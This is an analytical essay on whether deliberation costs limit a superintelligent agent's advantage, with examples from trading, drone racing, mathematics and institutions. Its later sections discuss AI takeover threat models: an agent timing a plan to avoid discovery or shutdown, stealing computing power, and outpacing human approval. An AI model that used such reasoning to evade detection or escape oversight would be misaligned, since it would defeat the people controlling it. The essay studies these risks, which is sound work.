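| High-frequency trading | Microseconds | About 0.2 seconds, too slow to take part | 29 microseconds for the fastest specialized system |
| Drone racing | Milliseconds | 220 milliseconds | 40 milliseconds for a specialized drone |
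| Emergencies and combat | Seconds to minutes | Seconds in a familiar situation, often longer in a strange one | Half a second to 19 seconds for general models |
| Software | Days | Months or years for a large rewrite | 11 days to rewrite 535,000 lines |
| Mathematics | Years, often with no deadline | No proof of one 1991 conjecture in 35 years | A proof of it in October 2026 |
| Experimental science, business, politics | Months or years | Days to months of thought per decision | Minutes to days of thought, then the same wait for results |

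The entries for slow activities are rough, and the last row is an estimate, not a measurement.

### Trading in microseconds

When a share's price changes on one exchange, offers to sell it at the old price may remain open on others for an instant. Fast firms race to accept these outdated offers, and the firms that made them race to cancel. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, showed that someone profits from outdated offers even if every firm learns of the price change at the same moment and has the same technology, because exchanges handle orders one at a time and one has to come first.

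Aquilina and colleagues studied races between traders using every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about 350 companies' shares over 43 days in 2015. The messages show who lost each race because they include orders that arrived too late, which ordinary market records leave out. The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median margin was 46 microseconds. For each of these shares, races took up about 0.04 seconds of the trading day but accounted for 22 percent of the trading volume.

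Nobody can deliberate usefully in 46 microseconds, so people decide beforehand which price changes should trigger an order and how to send it. Light travels only about 14 kilometres in that time, so a firm whose computer is that much farther from the exchange would lose a typical race to an otherwise identical rival. Firms build their trading rules into hardware, rent space beside the exchange's computers and pay for microwave links between cities. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that the most important investment may be in skilled people.

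Six firms won 82 percent of the races, but they also accounted for 87 percent of the losses, because they took part in so many. Preparation gave these firms a large advantage over everyone else but a much smaller one over each other. In about 4 percent of races, the winning message reached the exchange slightly after the losing one and won because of random delays in the exchange's equipment.

The profit from winning a race is also limited. An average race was worth about £2, and the researchers, extrapolating from London, estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Budish and colleagues studied two investments that track the same American share index and found that greater speed did not increase the profit available. Between 2005 and 2011, the median duration of a profitable price difference fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit per trade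 hardly changed, so a firm had to keep getting faster just to keep its share.

The exchange could remove most of this time pressure by collecting orders for a short interval and then processing them together, as Budish and colleagues propose, so that firms compete on price. If the interval were a tenth of a second, two orders arriving 46 microseconds apart would fall into different batches only about once in 2,200 races. A firm with better judgement but slower equipment would then have a fair chance.

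Greater intelligence already confers an advantage in the slower trades that make up most of the market. In the trading simulation described earlier, the largest model made the most money although smaller ones were faster. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, lists latency among the main obstacles for language models that trade. But a model that takes 19 seconds to respond can still make a sound investment if the opportunity lasts a week.

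### Racing drones

Kaufmann and colleagues' drone, Swift, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, and its best time was half a second faster than any of theirs. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone travels about 6 metres in the time a human pilot takes to react, and about 1 metre in the 40 milliseconds Swift takes. On average, Swift took off 120 milliseconds before the human pilots. It also made tighter turns, possibly because it was trained to plan over a longer stretch of the track than human pilots, who plan at most about one gate ahead.

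Swift did almost no deliberating in the air. A small neural network converted estimates of the drone's position and speed into commands. The researchers first trained it in a simulator for 50 minutes on one workstation. They then used about 50 seconds of real flight to make the simulator more accurate, and trained the network further. The human pilots had a week to practise on the track.

In simulation, the researchers also tried a more traditional controller, which followed a route calculated in advance to be the fastest possible. This controller had the best lap time when the simulated drone behaved exactly as the calculation assumed. When the researchers added realistic errors in perception or more accurate aerodynamics, it could not finish a lap, while Swift finished in every condition. A trained policy can respond when the drone drifts off course, so it depends less on an accurate forecast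 than a fixed route does.

Later results have been mixed. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes how a drone from Delft University of Technology won a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, beating three human world champions in a row. It used a single camera and motion sensors, with no outside tracking system. Its times in the first two rounds were 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while the best human time in the tournament was 19.14. Neither finalist has a recorded time, so the final adds little evidence about speed. At least two other teams' autonomous drones lost to people in the first round without recording a time, so the winner's advantage came from its particular design.

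*On Your Own* (2025) describes another autonomous drone that beat professional pilots in an arena with tracking equipment. The drone was competitive with a champion in an arena without tracking equipment, where the team could not use precise measurements to tune it.

In January 2026 a human pilot, Minchan Kim, beat an autonomous drone from the Technology Innovation Institute by five races to four, according to Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*. Kim often let the drone take an early lead, flew cleanly and waited for it to crash. In the last race the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. A researcher on the drone's team said that Kim could carry on after a fall but their drone could not, and that unfamiliar lighting or turbulence from a nearby drone could make it lose control.

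A 5–4 result is too close to show that either side was better. Swift lost ten races in all, eight through collisions and only two because it was slower. These drones react several times faster than people and are usually faster around the track, but they cope worse with events that their training did not cover. Swift also had no information about its opponent, so it took the same risks whether it was winning or losing, while a human pilot who was safely ahead could slow down.

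A racer partly sets its own time pressure by choosing how fast to fly. In the AI Grand Prix, a 2026 contest between autonomous drones, the teams did not know exactly where the gates would be. Brejlová reports in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* that one team's drone flew into the first gate at full speed and broke apart. A Czech team's drone looked for each gate in turn, flew through it carefully and qualified for the final in ninth place.

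Quick reactions have not yet been enough for autonomous cars to match human drivers in racing. Maher (2026) reported in *AI is getting frighteningly close to matching F1 drivers around a circuit* that they were still a few seconds slower than humans in September 2026.

### Emergencies and combat

When a decision can wait for seconds or minutes, both a good first guess and quick reasoning can help. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* retells a case from the psychologist Gary Klein. A fire lieutenant's crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire in a one-storey house, with little effect. The room was also too hot and too quiet for a small kitchen fire. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed as soon as they had left. The main fire was in a basement he did not know about.

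He had seen enough kitchen fires to notice that something was wrong with this one, and he didn't need to work out where the fire was because leaving was a safe response to almost any explanation. Someone without that experience might have reasoned their way to the answer, but probably not before the floor collapsed. The story shows how experience can replace deliberation when a cautious action is available, but a single success doesn't show how reliable such feelings are, since people retell the cases in which the feeling was right.

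Some emergencies leave current AI models barely enough time to respond. Suppose a ship's radar is 20 metres above the water and a missile approaches 5 metres above the waves. The horizon hides the missile until it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, the missile arrives about 90 seconds later, so a model that takes 19 seconds per response has time for four responses. At 1,000 metres per second, it arrives after 28 seconds, and the model has time for only one. If an aircraft spots the faster missile from 100 kilometres away, the model has time for five. Planning better before the attack, such as by keeping an aircraft on watch, may therefore help more than reasoning better during it.

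A general model could help design the defence and leave the last seconds of the attack to a specialized system. Trading firms divide the work this way.

### Software and mathematics

A program changes little while an engineer considers how to rewrite it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the engineer Jarred Sumner described how Anthropic's model Claude rewrote Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in the programming language Rust. The work took 11 days under one engineer's supervision. The original had about 535,000 lines, so Claude converted nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than anyone could write by hand.

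The main deliberation cost in such work is computing power. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex newsletter, November 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. The engineer who did most of the work put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. Five engineers paid $150,000 each would cost $750,000 for one year. This comparison somewhat overstates the savings, because GitHub also had to pay the engineer and the team that supported the work.

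Software rewrites suit AI models particularly well because engineers can check the new program against the old one. A new product has no older version to check against, so its developers may have to wait for customers to try it.

In mathematics, a problem can stay open for decades without becoming harder. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Its models found the proof on October 18, and a computer-checkable version was ready the next day. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points.

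Human mathematicians had 35 years to solve the first problem and 80 to solve the second. If extra time always let a weaker reasoner catch up, people should have easily solved both problems first. The results do not show whether the models had better ideas or did more thinking, because a machine that did centuries of human work in a few days would produce much the same results. In either case, the slower side lost even though there was no deadline. The cost of computation limits which problems a laboratory can attempt, so a richer laboratory can attempt more.

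### When experiments take most of the time

If an agent could think instantly, any delay that remained would have a cause other than deliberation. The blog essay *Intermediate Superintelligence* gives some everyday examples of such delays. A worker on an assembly line cannot go faster than the line, and a support agent can talk only as fast as the customer. Likewise, a drug trial that follows patients for two years takes two years however clever its designers are.

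In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggests asking how large the marginal returns to intelligence are and what else limits progress. Intelligence may add little once something else, such as experiments or data, is in short supply, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots.

A simple model shows how much waiting matters. Suppose a project needs *n* rounds of experiments, one after another. Each round takes *h* months of thinking at human speed and then *w* months of waiting for results. An agent that thinks *k* times as fast finishes after

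n(h/k + w)

months. These are the results with invented figures:

| Agent | Rounds | Thinking per round | Waiting per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 10 | 2 months | 10 months | 10 years |
| Thinks 100 times as fast | 10 | Less than a day | 10 months | 8.4 years |
| Chooses better experiments | 5 | 2 months | 10 months | 5 years |
| Does both | 5 | Less than a day | 10 months | 4.2 years |
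| Does both and finds a quicker experiment | 5 | Less than a day | 5 months | 2.1 years |

Thinking a hundred times as fast shortens the project by only a sixth, because most of the time is spent waiting for experiments. Choosing better experiments halves its length. Everyone who runs a given experiment has to wait equally long for it, but a better scientist needs fewer experiments and may invent a quicker kind. A rich laboratory can also run several at once, if they don't depend on each other's results. If only the first to finish gets the reward, as with a patent, finishing in 4.2 years instead of 5 may be worth as much as finishing in one year.

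Nobody knows how far better choices could reduce the number of experiments. *Intermediate Superintelligence* considers this question for AI research, where each large experiment needs a lot of computing time. A superintelligent researcher might be three times as productive as people if progress mostly requires many small steps in sequence, or a thousand times as productive if human researchers keep missing breakthroughs that the existing data already make possible. The essay does not choose between these possibilities, and its remarks on what AI can do are now out of date. But the two possibilities still describe the disagreement well, because they depend on how much of the delay is unavoidable and how much comes from human mistakes.

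### Missing data and unpredictable systems

Sometimes the information needed for a decision does not exist yet. Amodei's example is particle physics, where researchers have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. More intelligence cannot replace missing measurements, but it can help an agent extract more from existing ones and decide which to make next.

Lack of feedback causes similar trouble. Sotala cites James Shanteau's 1992 list of how well experts perform in different professions. Weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants perform well, while stock brokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts do not. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right. Someone who decides on parole may wait years to find out, and never learns what would have happened to the prisoners who stayed in jail. A machine with only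 the same records would have the same difficulty, however long it thought about them.

Agents face these limits equally only if they have the same data. A company with private records of a billion purchases can answer questions that a more intelligent rival without those records cannot.

Other systems are hard to predict even with plenty of data. Sotala summarizes an earlier argument by Anderson and Lawrence that intelligence brings little benefit beyond a certain point. As an agent looks further ahead in a complex environment, the number of possibilities it has to consider grows rapidly, and small errors in its information grow too.

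Suppose a weather forecast starts with an error one-thousandth the size that would make it useless, and the error doubles every two days. The forecast lasts about 20 days. If the original measurements were 1,000 times as precise, it would last about 40 days, and each further 20 days would require another thousandfold improvement. With the old measurements, more thought could not extend the forecast past about day 20, even with a perfect model of the weather.

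Sotala accepts that such limits are real but replies that people need not be close to them. If a poor model makes a forecaster's predictions useless after 5 days, a better reasoner with the same measurements could gain up to 15 more before reaching the limit they both face. Scientists can estimate how much weather forecasts could still improve, but nobody has a comparable estimate for wars, elections or markets. We therefore can't conclude from unpredictability that superhuman intelligence would be of little use there, or from Sotala's reply that it would be of great use.

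An agent can also manage without long forecasts if it reacts quickly enough to correct its course as events happen. The Delft drone's network issued new commands 500 times a second, so it did not need to predict every gust over a whole lap. A slower agent has to predict further ahead. Unpredictability may therefore increase the value of speed while reducing the value of long-range planning.

### Waiting for institutions

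A regulator that takes six months to answer an application delays a brilliant applicant as long as a mediocre one. Elections, court cases and parliamentary votes also have timetables that hardly depend on how fast the participants think. Amodei mentions nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that worked but had much less effect than they might have, partly because of regulation.

Institutional delays vary more between agents than the other limits do. A better applicant may get approval on the first attempt when others need three. Someone with political influence may get a faster answer, and a company can move its work to a country with looser rules. An agent willing to break the law doesn't wait for permission at all, although it risks being caught. Physical limits can't be avoided in these ways, since no agent can send a signal faster than light.

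Amodei expects that intelligence would gradually find ways around many of the limits, for example by replacing slow experiments on animals with faster ones on cells. He predicts that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, a tenfold acceleration. Amodei heads a company that sells AI, and his forecast assumes millions of copies of a model, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. On these assumptions, the amount of thinking would grow far more than the pace of discovery, mostly because discovery would still have to wait for cells to grow, patients to respond and officials to decide.

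## How decisive would a superintelligent agent's advantage be?

An agent can win a contest despite long delays if they hold its opponents back more. Whether deliberation costs would limit a superintelligent agent's advantage therefore depends on which side they hurt more. The argument that they would limit it has four premises:

1. The contests that decide who holds power are urgent, so neither side can think for long.
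2. A given amount of thinking sets the stronger agent back as much as it does its opponents.
3. The stronger agent cannot do its thinking beforehand.
4. It cannot choose when to act.

If all four are true, a superintelligent agent has no time to find its best plans. Its advantage is still small only if that advantage depends on finding them. An agent with much better first guesses would still usually win.

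### Testing the premises

Many of the contests that matter most are not urgent. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman give examples of what an AI system might have to do to take over the world, such as setting up many companies, running successful political campaigns in several countries and building secret laboratories. Each would take months or years, so the system would lose little by thinking for another day. Urgent moments would still arise, for instance if someone discovered a secret laboratory, but a good planner would try to avoid them.

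Thinking may also delay one side less than the other. *Superintelligence 5* (Katja Grace, 2014), part of a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book, gives his estimate that the components of a digital mind would be ten million times faster than neurons. A mind made of fast components could still be slow, because each thought may take a huge number of steps. GPT-6.1-sol, for example, took about 19 seconds to choose a move in a video game. But an agent that did think 100 times as fast as a person would do more than eight years' worth of human thinking in a month.

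Both sides can do some of their thinking beforehand. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. The company is slow, but an employee can respond at once because managers worked out the procedures long before. An attacker knows which contest is coming, while defenders have to prepare for many. The attacker can search for flaws in widely used software for months before anyone else knows there is a conflict. Other contests, such as elections, are much harder to rehearse.

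The side that starts a conflict usually chooses when to act, but the risk that opponents will discover the plan or switch the agent off can limit this choice. Suppose an agent's plan has a chance of 1 − e<sup>−kt</sup> of working after *t* months of thought, and that it fails if opponents discover it first. At human speed (*k* = 1), a month of thought gives a 63 percent chance, ignoring discovery. The next table shows when the agent should act and how likely it is to succeed.

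| Average time before discovery | At human speed | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 100 months | 95% (acts after 4.6 months) | 99% (acts after 3 weeks) |
| 10 months | 72% (acts after 2.4 months) | 95% (acts after 2 weeks) |
| 1 month | 25% (acts after 3 weeks) | 72% (acts after 1 week) |

In the model, vigilant opponents greatly reduce an agent's chances of success, but an agent that thinks ten times as fast as a human does as well as a human-speed agent that has ten times as long before discovery. Opponents would have to detect a faster agent's plans sooner to keep its chances low. The model assumes that fast thinking is no easier to notice than slow thinking, although heavy use of computing power might give the agent away.

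Each premise is false in some contests, and an agent that can choose its contests will prefer those.

### How a lead could become decisive

Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), compares humanity's possible future with the position of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on themselves. He describes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks as people do but much faster, a collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice. Speed superintelligence bears most directly on deliberation costs, because it would lose less time than its opponents for the same amount of thought.

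An agent far more capable than people might still lack a decisive strategic advantage, because other agents might be equally capable. In *Superintelligence 7*, Grace (2014) summarizes Bostrom's view that the outcome depends on the gap between the leading project and the next. In his historical examples, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead. A lead of a given length matters more when ability grows faster. A project six months ahead is 1.4 times as capable as its rival if ability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Miles Brundage's *superintelligence review* notes that Bostrom does not rule out a slow rise in ability, but thinks a fast or moderate one deserves serious attention.

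AI systems might quickly become more intelligent if they improved themselves. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how large the returns to such self-improvement would be. Suppose each improvement makes possible another that is *k* times as large. If *k* is 0.5, all the improvements together add up to only twice the first. If *k* is above 1, the improvements keep growing until something else stops them.

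Yudkowsky illustrates this with nuclear reactors, in which *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. In the first artificial reactor, in 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew so slowly because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If *k* had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

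Deliberating, building chips and running experiments would each add to the delay between rounds of self-improvement. These delays help determine how much a six-month lead is worth, but not whether *k* is above 1.

Yudkowsky also argues that speed is valuable because many discoveries depend on earlier ones, so an extra decade does far more for science than extra scientists. Most laboratories close overnight, which suggests to him that their progress depends more on how fast researchers think than on how fast the equipment works. This is less convincing for medical research, since a drug trial continues while the researchers sleep. Yudkowsky accepts that a fast mind might spend much of its time waiting for slow instruments. He compares it to a high-speed civilization in a box with slow internet access, which would work hard to find faster ways to act.

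However, he expects continuing self-improvement to come more from better algorithms than from faster hardware, which he does not expect to be a main cause. His case for a large advantage therefore rests partly on lower deliberation costs and partly on high returns to improving how a system thinks.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed an opposing view to Grace's summary, doubts that a small group could get far enough ahead. New technologies usually spread because their owners gain more by selling them than hoarding them. Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considers conceivable but unlikely. A reader replied that the team could steal resources, or defeat a small but important part of the world, such as its armies. Christiano answered that other people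 would be more likely to seize a dominant company's assets by force than to let it steal theirs. His objection concerns the group's size and the spread of technology, so it would still apply if thinking took no time.

### Diminishing returns to computing power

In some tasks, equal additions of computing power have produced less and less improvement. In January 2018 the computer scientist Edward Felten argued on the blog of Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, that this might prevent an intelligence explosion. The Elo ratings of chess programs had risen in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. If designing better machines is similar, each machine will be only slightly better than its predecessor at designing the next. In Felten's formula, the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. A machine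 whose intelligence rose from 100 units to 1,000 would then improve only one and a half times as fast as before.

Felten's argument rests on the returns to computation, not on time pressure, and deliberation costs matter to it only because computing power is expensive. It concerns how fast machines can improve themselves, which is a separate question from how often a better machine wins. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 200 Elo points, a player with ten times its rival's computing power scores 76 percent, one with 1,000 times as much 97 percent, and one with a million times as much 99.9 percent. Diminishing returns to computing power can therefore still leave the weaker player with almost nothing.

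A similar argument uses computational complexity theory. Many important problems become so much harder as they grow that even a far better agent can solve only slightly larger ones. If each additional item doubles the time a problem takes, a computer 1,000 times as fast can handle only about ten more items in the same time. In the version of the argument that the writer Gwern Branwen reconstructs in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, solving slightly larger problems brings slightly larger rewards, which have only small consequences in the long run.

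Branwen disputes nearly every step. An agent rarely needs a perfect solution, and good approximations can be much easier to find. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a hard problem, yet researchers have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05 percent of the shortest. Agents can also change the problem, as when a warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way follows markings on the floor. Complexity theory also ignores constant factors in speed, which can decide a race, as with the mail-sorting machines.

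Finally, slightly better decisions can lead to much larger rewards. Branwen compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak, rated about 2,882, with the 2016 chess engine Komodo, rated 3,358. Under the Elo formula, Komodo would be expected to score 94 percent of the points against Carlsen, and Branwen calculates that it would win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches. A shipping company that saves 1 or 2 percent on its routes may gain a major advantage if its profit margin is only a few percent.

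Branwen's examples show that small advantages can have large effects, but he chose cases with a single winner or very thin margins. A hospital that diagnoses 1 percent more of its patients correctly may only have slightly healthier patients. He concludes that complexity theory shows at most that neither people nor machines are omnipotent. In other words, it supports the weak thesis, that deliberation costs limit every agent's performance, but not the strong thesis, that they narrow the gap between more and less intelligent agents.

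The forum post *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* (2026) accepts sharply diminishing returns but still predicts that the more intelligent side will win. It estimates that tenfold more computing power in training adds about 50 IQ points, though the figure could be anywhere from 25 to 100. At 50 points each, going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases, enough to start running into physical limits, and the solar system's resources would not be enough to reach an IQ of around 2,000. But the post argues that an AI system only 100 points above its opponents could reliably beat them if it could choose what to compete on, because it could find problems that only it could solve.

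Nobody has tested this prediction, and the IQ scale has no clear meaning far above the human range. The condition about terrain also matters, because an opponent that can force a fight that is over a simple problem or has to end within seconds may remove most of the advantage.

### What more thinking cannot find out

Barak and Edelman expect AI systems to surpass people in many fields, including software engineering and parts of science, but not to gain a decisive advantage in leadership. They distinguish short-term goals, such as designing a bridge, from long-term ones, such as raising a company's value over a decade. An engineer can test a design before anyone builds it, but nobody can be confident that a ten-year strategy will work until someone has carried it out. Over longer periods, events become so unpredictable that a sophisticated forecaster does no better than one using a simple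 rule.

Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests as evidence that leadership doesn't depend mainly on processing information well. If it did, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 percent. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored only about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average and earned a third as much as the executives.

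The data show what companies look for in an executive, which may differ from what would help an executive most. Executives of companies with 10 to 24 employees scored only 0.4 standard deviations above average, so the larger companies did choose people with higher scores. All of these men thought at roughly the same speed, so we can learn little from their scores about an executive who could do a year's thinking in a day.

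This case for a limited advantage rests on unpredictability, not deliberation costs. If Barak and Edelman are right, even an agent that thought instantly could not foresee the result of a ten-year plan, although it could revise the plan as events unfolded. A commenter on their essay objected that showing that most long-term plans would fail is not enough, because an AI system needs to find only one that people cannot match.

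Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument, quoted in the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, Noahpinion. They think trained people, especially in teams with simple tools, are already close to the limit of how well anyone can predict elections and other geopolitical events. If so, a more intelligent agent would predict them only slightly better, even with unlimited time.

François Chollet, an AI researcher known for his work on measuring machine intelligence, went further in March 2026, when he conjectured in posts quoted by Noahpinion that intelligence has an upper bound. He regards intelligence as a conversion ratio, which Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* (2026) explains as how efficiently a system turns experience into models that apply to new situations. Chollet writes that increasing this ratio is like "making the ball rounder", and eventually the ball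 is so round that further improvements hardly matter. He had previously written "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" (2017), to which Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Suppose that people already learn from experience at 90 percent of the maximum possible efficiency. The best possible machine would then learn only about 11 percent more from the same experience. But it could get through 1,000 times as much experience in the same time, or reason 1,000 times as fast about what it had learned. Chollet's conjecture does not depend on deliberation costs, and it is compatible with a large advantage from speed.

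Chollet recognizes that machines will have greater speed and better memory, but says people can mostly get these benefits from external tools. Towell objects that a person who stores 500 facts in a notebook can still relate only a few of them at a time. His main example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins from thousands of interactions between their parts. People had worked on that problem for decades, with supercomputers, without solving it. Towell also thinks people are close to optimal only for the kinds of problems their ancestors faced.

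AlphaFold also gives Chollet's argument some support, because it is a tool whose predictions biologists now use. Whether a tool can replace speed depends on how much time its user has. Suppose a program answers in one second and its user needs a minute to read the answer and decide what to do. Making the program 100 times as fast would shorten the whole process by less than 2 percent. A biologist can easily spare the minute, but someone responding to an attack may not be able to.

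### Many copies thinking in parallel

Smith argues that AI could have enormous effects even if Chollet is right, because people can build more data centres and run more AI systems, while the number of human minds depends on the birth rate. Copies can divide the work, but they are not the same as one fast mind. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person who worked ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would be only a little quicker than one.

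Suppose that 10 percent of a task consists of steps that must be done in order, and that copies of an agent can share the rest without loss. Ten copies finish about five times as fast as one, and 1,000 copies finish 9.9 times as fast. Adding more copies can never make the work more than ten times as fast, whereas a single agent that thinks 100 times as fast finishes in a hundredth of the time.

Coordination causes further losses. Yudkowsky discusses a 1999 internet chess game between Garry Kasparov and the rest of the world. More than 50,000 people took part at some point, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Together they played far better than the best of them would have alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Kasparov had been reading his opponents' discussions, which makes the game weaker evidence about how well groups think. Unlike the voters, copies of an AI system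 could all have the skill of the best player, and they might be able to share their reasoning more fully than people can in words.

Copies can check each other's work too, but they tend to make the same mistakes. Averaging the estimates of 100 independent judges cuts the typical error to a tenth of one judge's. If their errors have a correlation of just 0.1, the 100 judges do only about as well as nine independent ones.

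Each copy also needs computing power, which costs money. *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* estimates that the computing power needed to run a million AI systems with an IQ of 140 could instead run a little over three million with an IQ of 90. An agent with a limited budget has to choose between a few capable copies and many weaker ones. If running one copy costs $10 an hour, $10 million pays for 1,000 copies for about six weeks. An opponent with $10 billion can run a million copies for just as long. Chips and electricity cost everyone about the same, so if money is the main deliberation cost, thinking does cost both sides about the same, and the richer side can do more of it. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that an AI system would steal computing power, which would remove this limit until someone noticed.

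Even a very large number of copies of a system may not act as one agent. Copies with the same goals might cooperate better than people do. But Grace notes that different organizations may control different copies, with each copy working for its owner. The copies could then together be more capable than all of humanity without a common plan.

### Defenders with more resources and their own AI

People facing a superintelligent agent could use AI tools of their own, so Barak and Edelman think the relevant comparison is between an AI system with long-term goals and people who have such tools. They imagine two competing companies, one run entirely by AI and the other led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. If most of the benefit of AI comes from work that people can check, the company led by a human also gets most of that benefit. They also suggest that AI tools could help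 people write provably secure software, which would let defenders do some of their computation before an attack.

Whether attack or defence is easier depends on how many things have to go right for each side. If an attacker needs to break into only one of 100 systems, and each has a 99 percent chance of resisting, the attacker succeeds 63 percent of the time. But taking over the world would presumably require many steps, and opponents might need to catch the agent only once to stop it. If a plan has 20 steps and each has a 95 percent chance of going undetected, the whole plan goes undetected 36 percent of the time. A more intelligent agent might improve these odds or find a plan with fewer steps, but it would still have to succeed at every step.

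An agent that starts with far fewer resources can sometimes win, as Leela does in handicap chess. Some readers of Grace's summary discussed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states with millions of people. Others pointed out that European diseases had spread among the population and that many local rebels had joined the Spanish. One replied that an AI system could also gain allies, for instance by advising one side in a human war. The conquests show that a large initial disadvantage need not be decisive, but they are poor evidence about intelligence, since nothing suggests that the Spanish reasoned better than the people they defeated.

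### A fast agent facing slow institutions

Yudkowsky distinguishes the point at which an AI system would begin to act faster than governments can respond from the point at which it would begin to act faster than individuals can. Governments have great power but take weeks or months to react, while individuals have less power but can react in minutes or seconds.

Suppose that an agent takes an hour to decide on each action, and that a government agency takes 30 days to respond. If each action takes a day to carry out, the agent can complete 28 before the agency responds. This large advantage comes from the agency's slowness. If each action takes two months, the agency responds before the agent completes even one. Thinking much faster would help the agent little in either case, because carrying out the actions takes up nearly all its time. If it decided in a second instead of an hour, it could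 complete 29 one-day actions instead of 28.

The argument for a limited advantage fails, at least in contests over software, money or public opinion, where actions take little time. An institution loses far more by deliberating than a superintelligent agent does, so the need to deliberate increases the agent's advantage. When the agent has to build factories or wait for experiments, the slowness of the physical work, rather than deliberation, may limit its advantage.

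Institutions can reduce the gap by deciding in advance what to do. A bank can freeze suspicious transfers automatically and let its staff investigate afterwards. Such rules work best against attacks that someone has anticipated, so an intelligent attacker would look for one that nobody had. Institutions can also slow the contest by requiring a waiting period before any large transfer, much as batching orders would remove most of the races between trading firms. The wait also gives the fast agent more time, but it helps the slower side more if an hour's work is enough to tell whether a transfer is fraudulent.

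### Several AI systems of similar speed

Suppose that several AI systems with different owners think at about the same speed, and that their owners pay similar prices for computing power. None of the systems can count on having much longer to prepare than the others, and each may have to act early because a rival might act first. The argument for a limited advantage is most plausible in this case. If one system is better only because it can eventually find deeper plans, its rivals may force it to act before it finds them.

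The argument still doesn't guarantee that the systems will be evenly matched. A system with better first guesses keeps its advantage under time pressure, and one with slightly better algorithms may improve faster between contests. If ability is doubling every month, even a short lead could become decisive. Weaker systems could join forces against the leader if they recognized the danger in time and could trust one another.

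A balance between AI systems would not necessarily keep people in control, either. The systems might reach agreements that ignored human interests, or people might be unable to follow a conflict between them. People who insist on approving each action slow down their own side. Suppose two systems each decide in ten seconds, but one then has to wait ten minutes for a person's approval. Its rival can make 61 decisions for each one that gets approved. The contest is once again between a fast agent and a slow institution. The defenders could let their system act without approval in an emergency, which would restore its speed but leave nobody to stop it from making a serious mistake.
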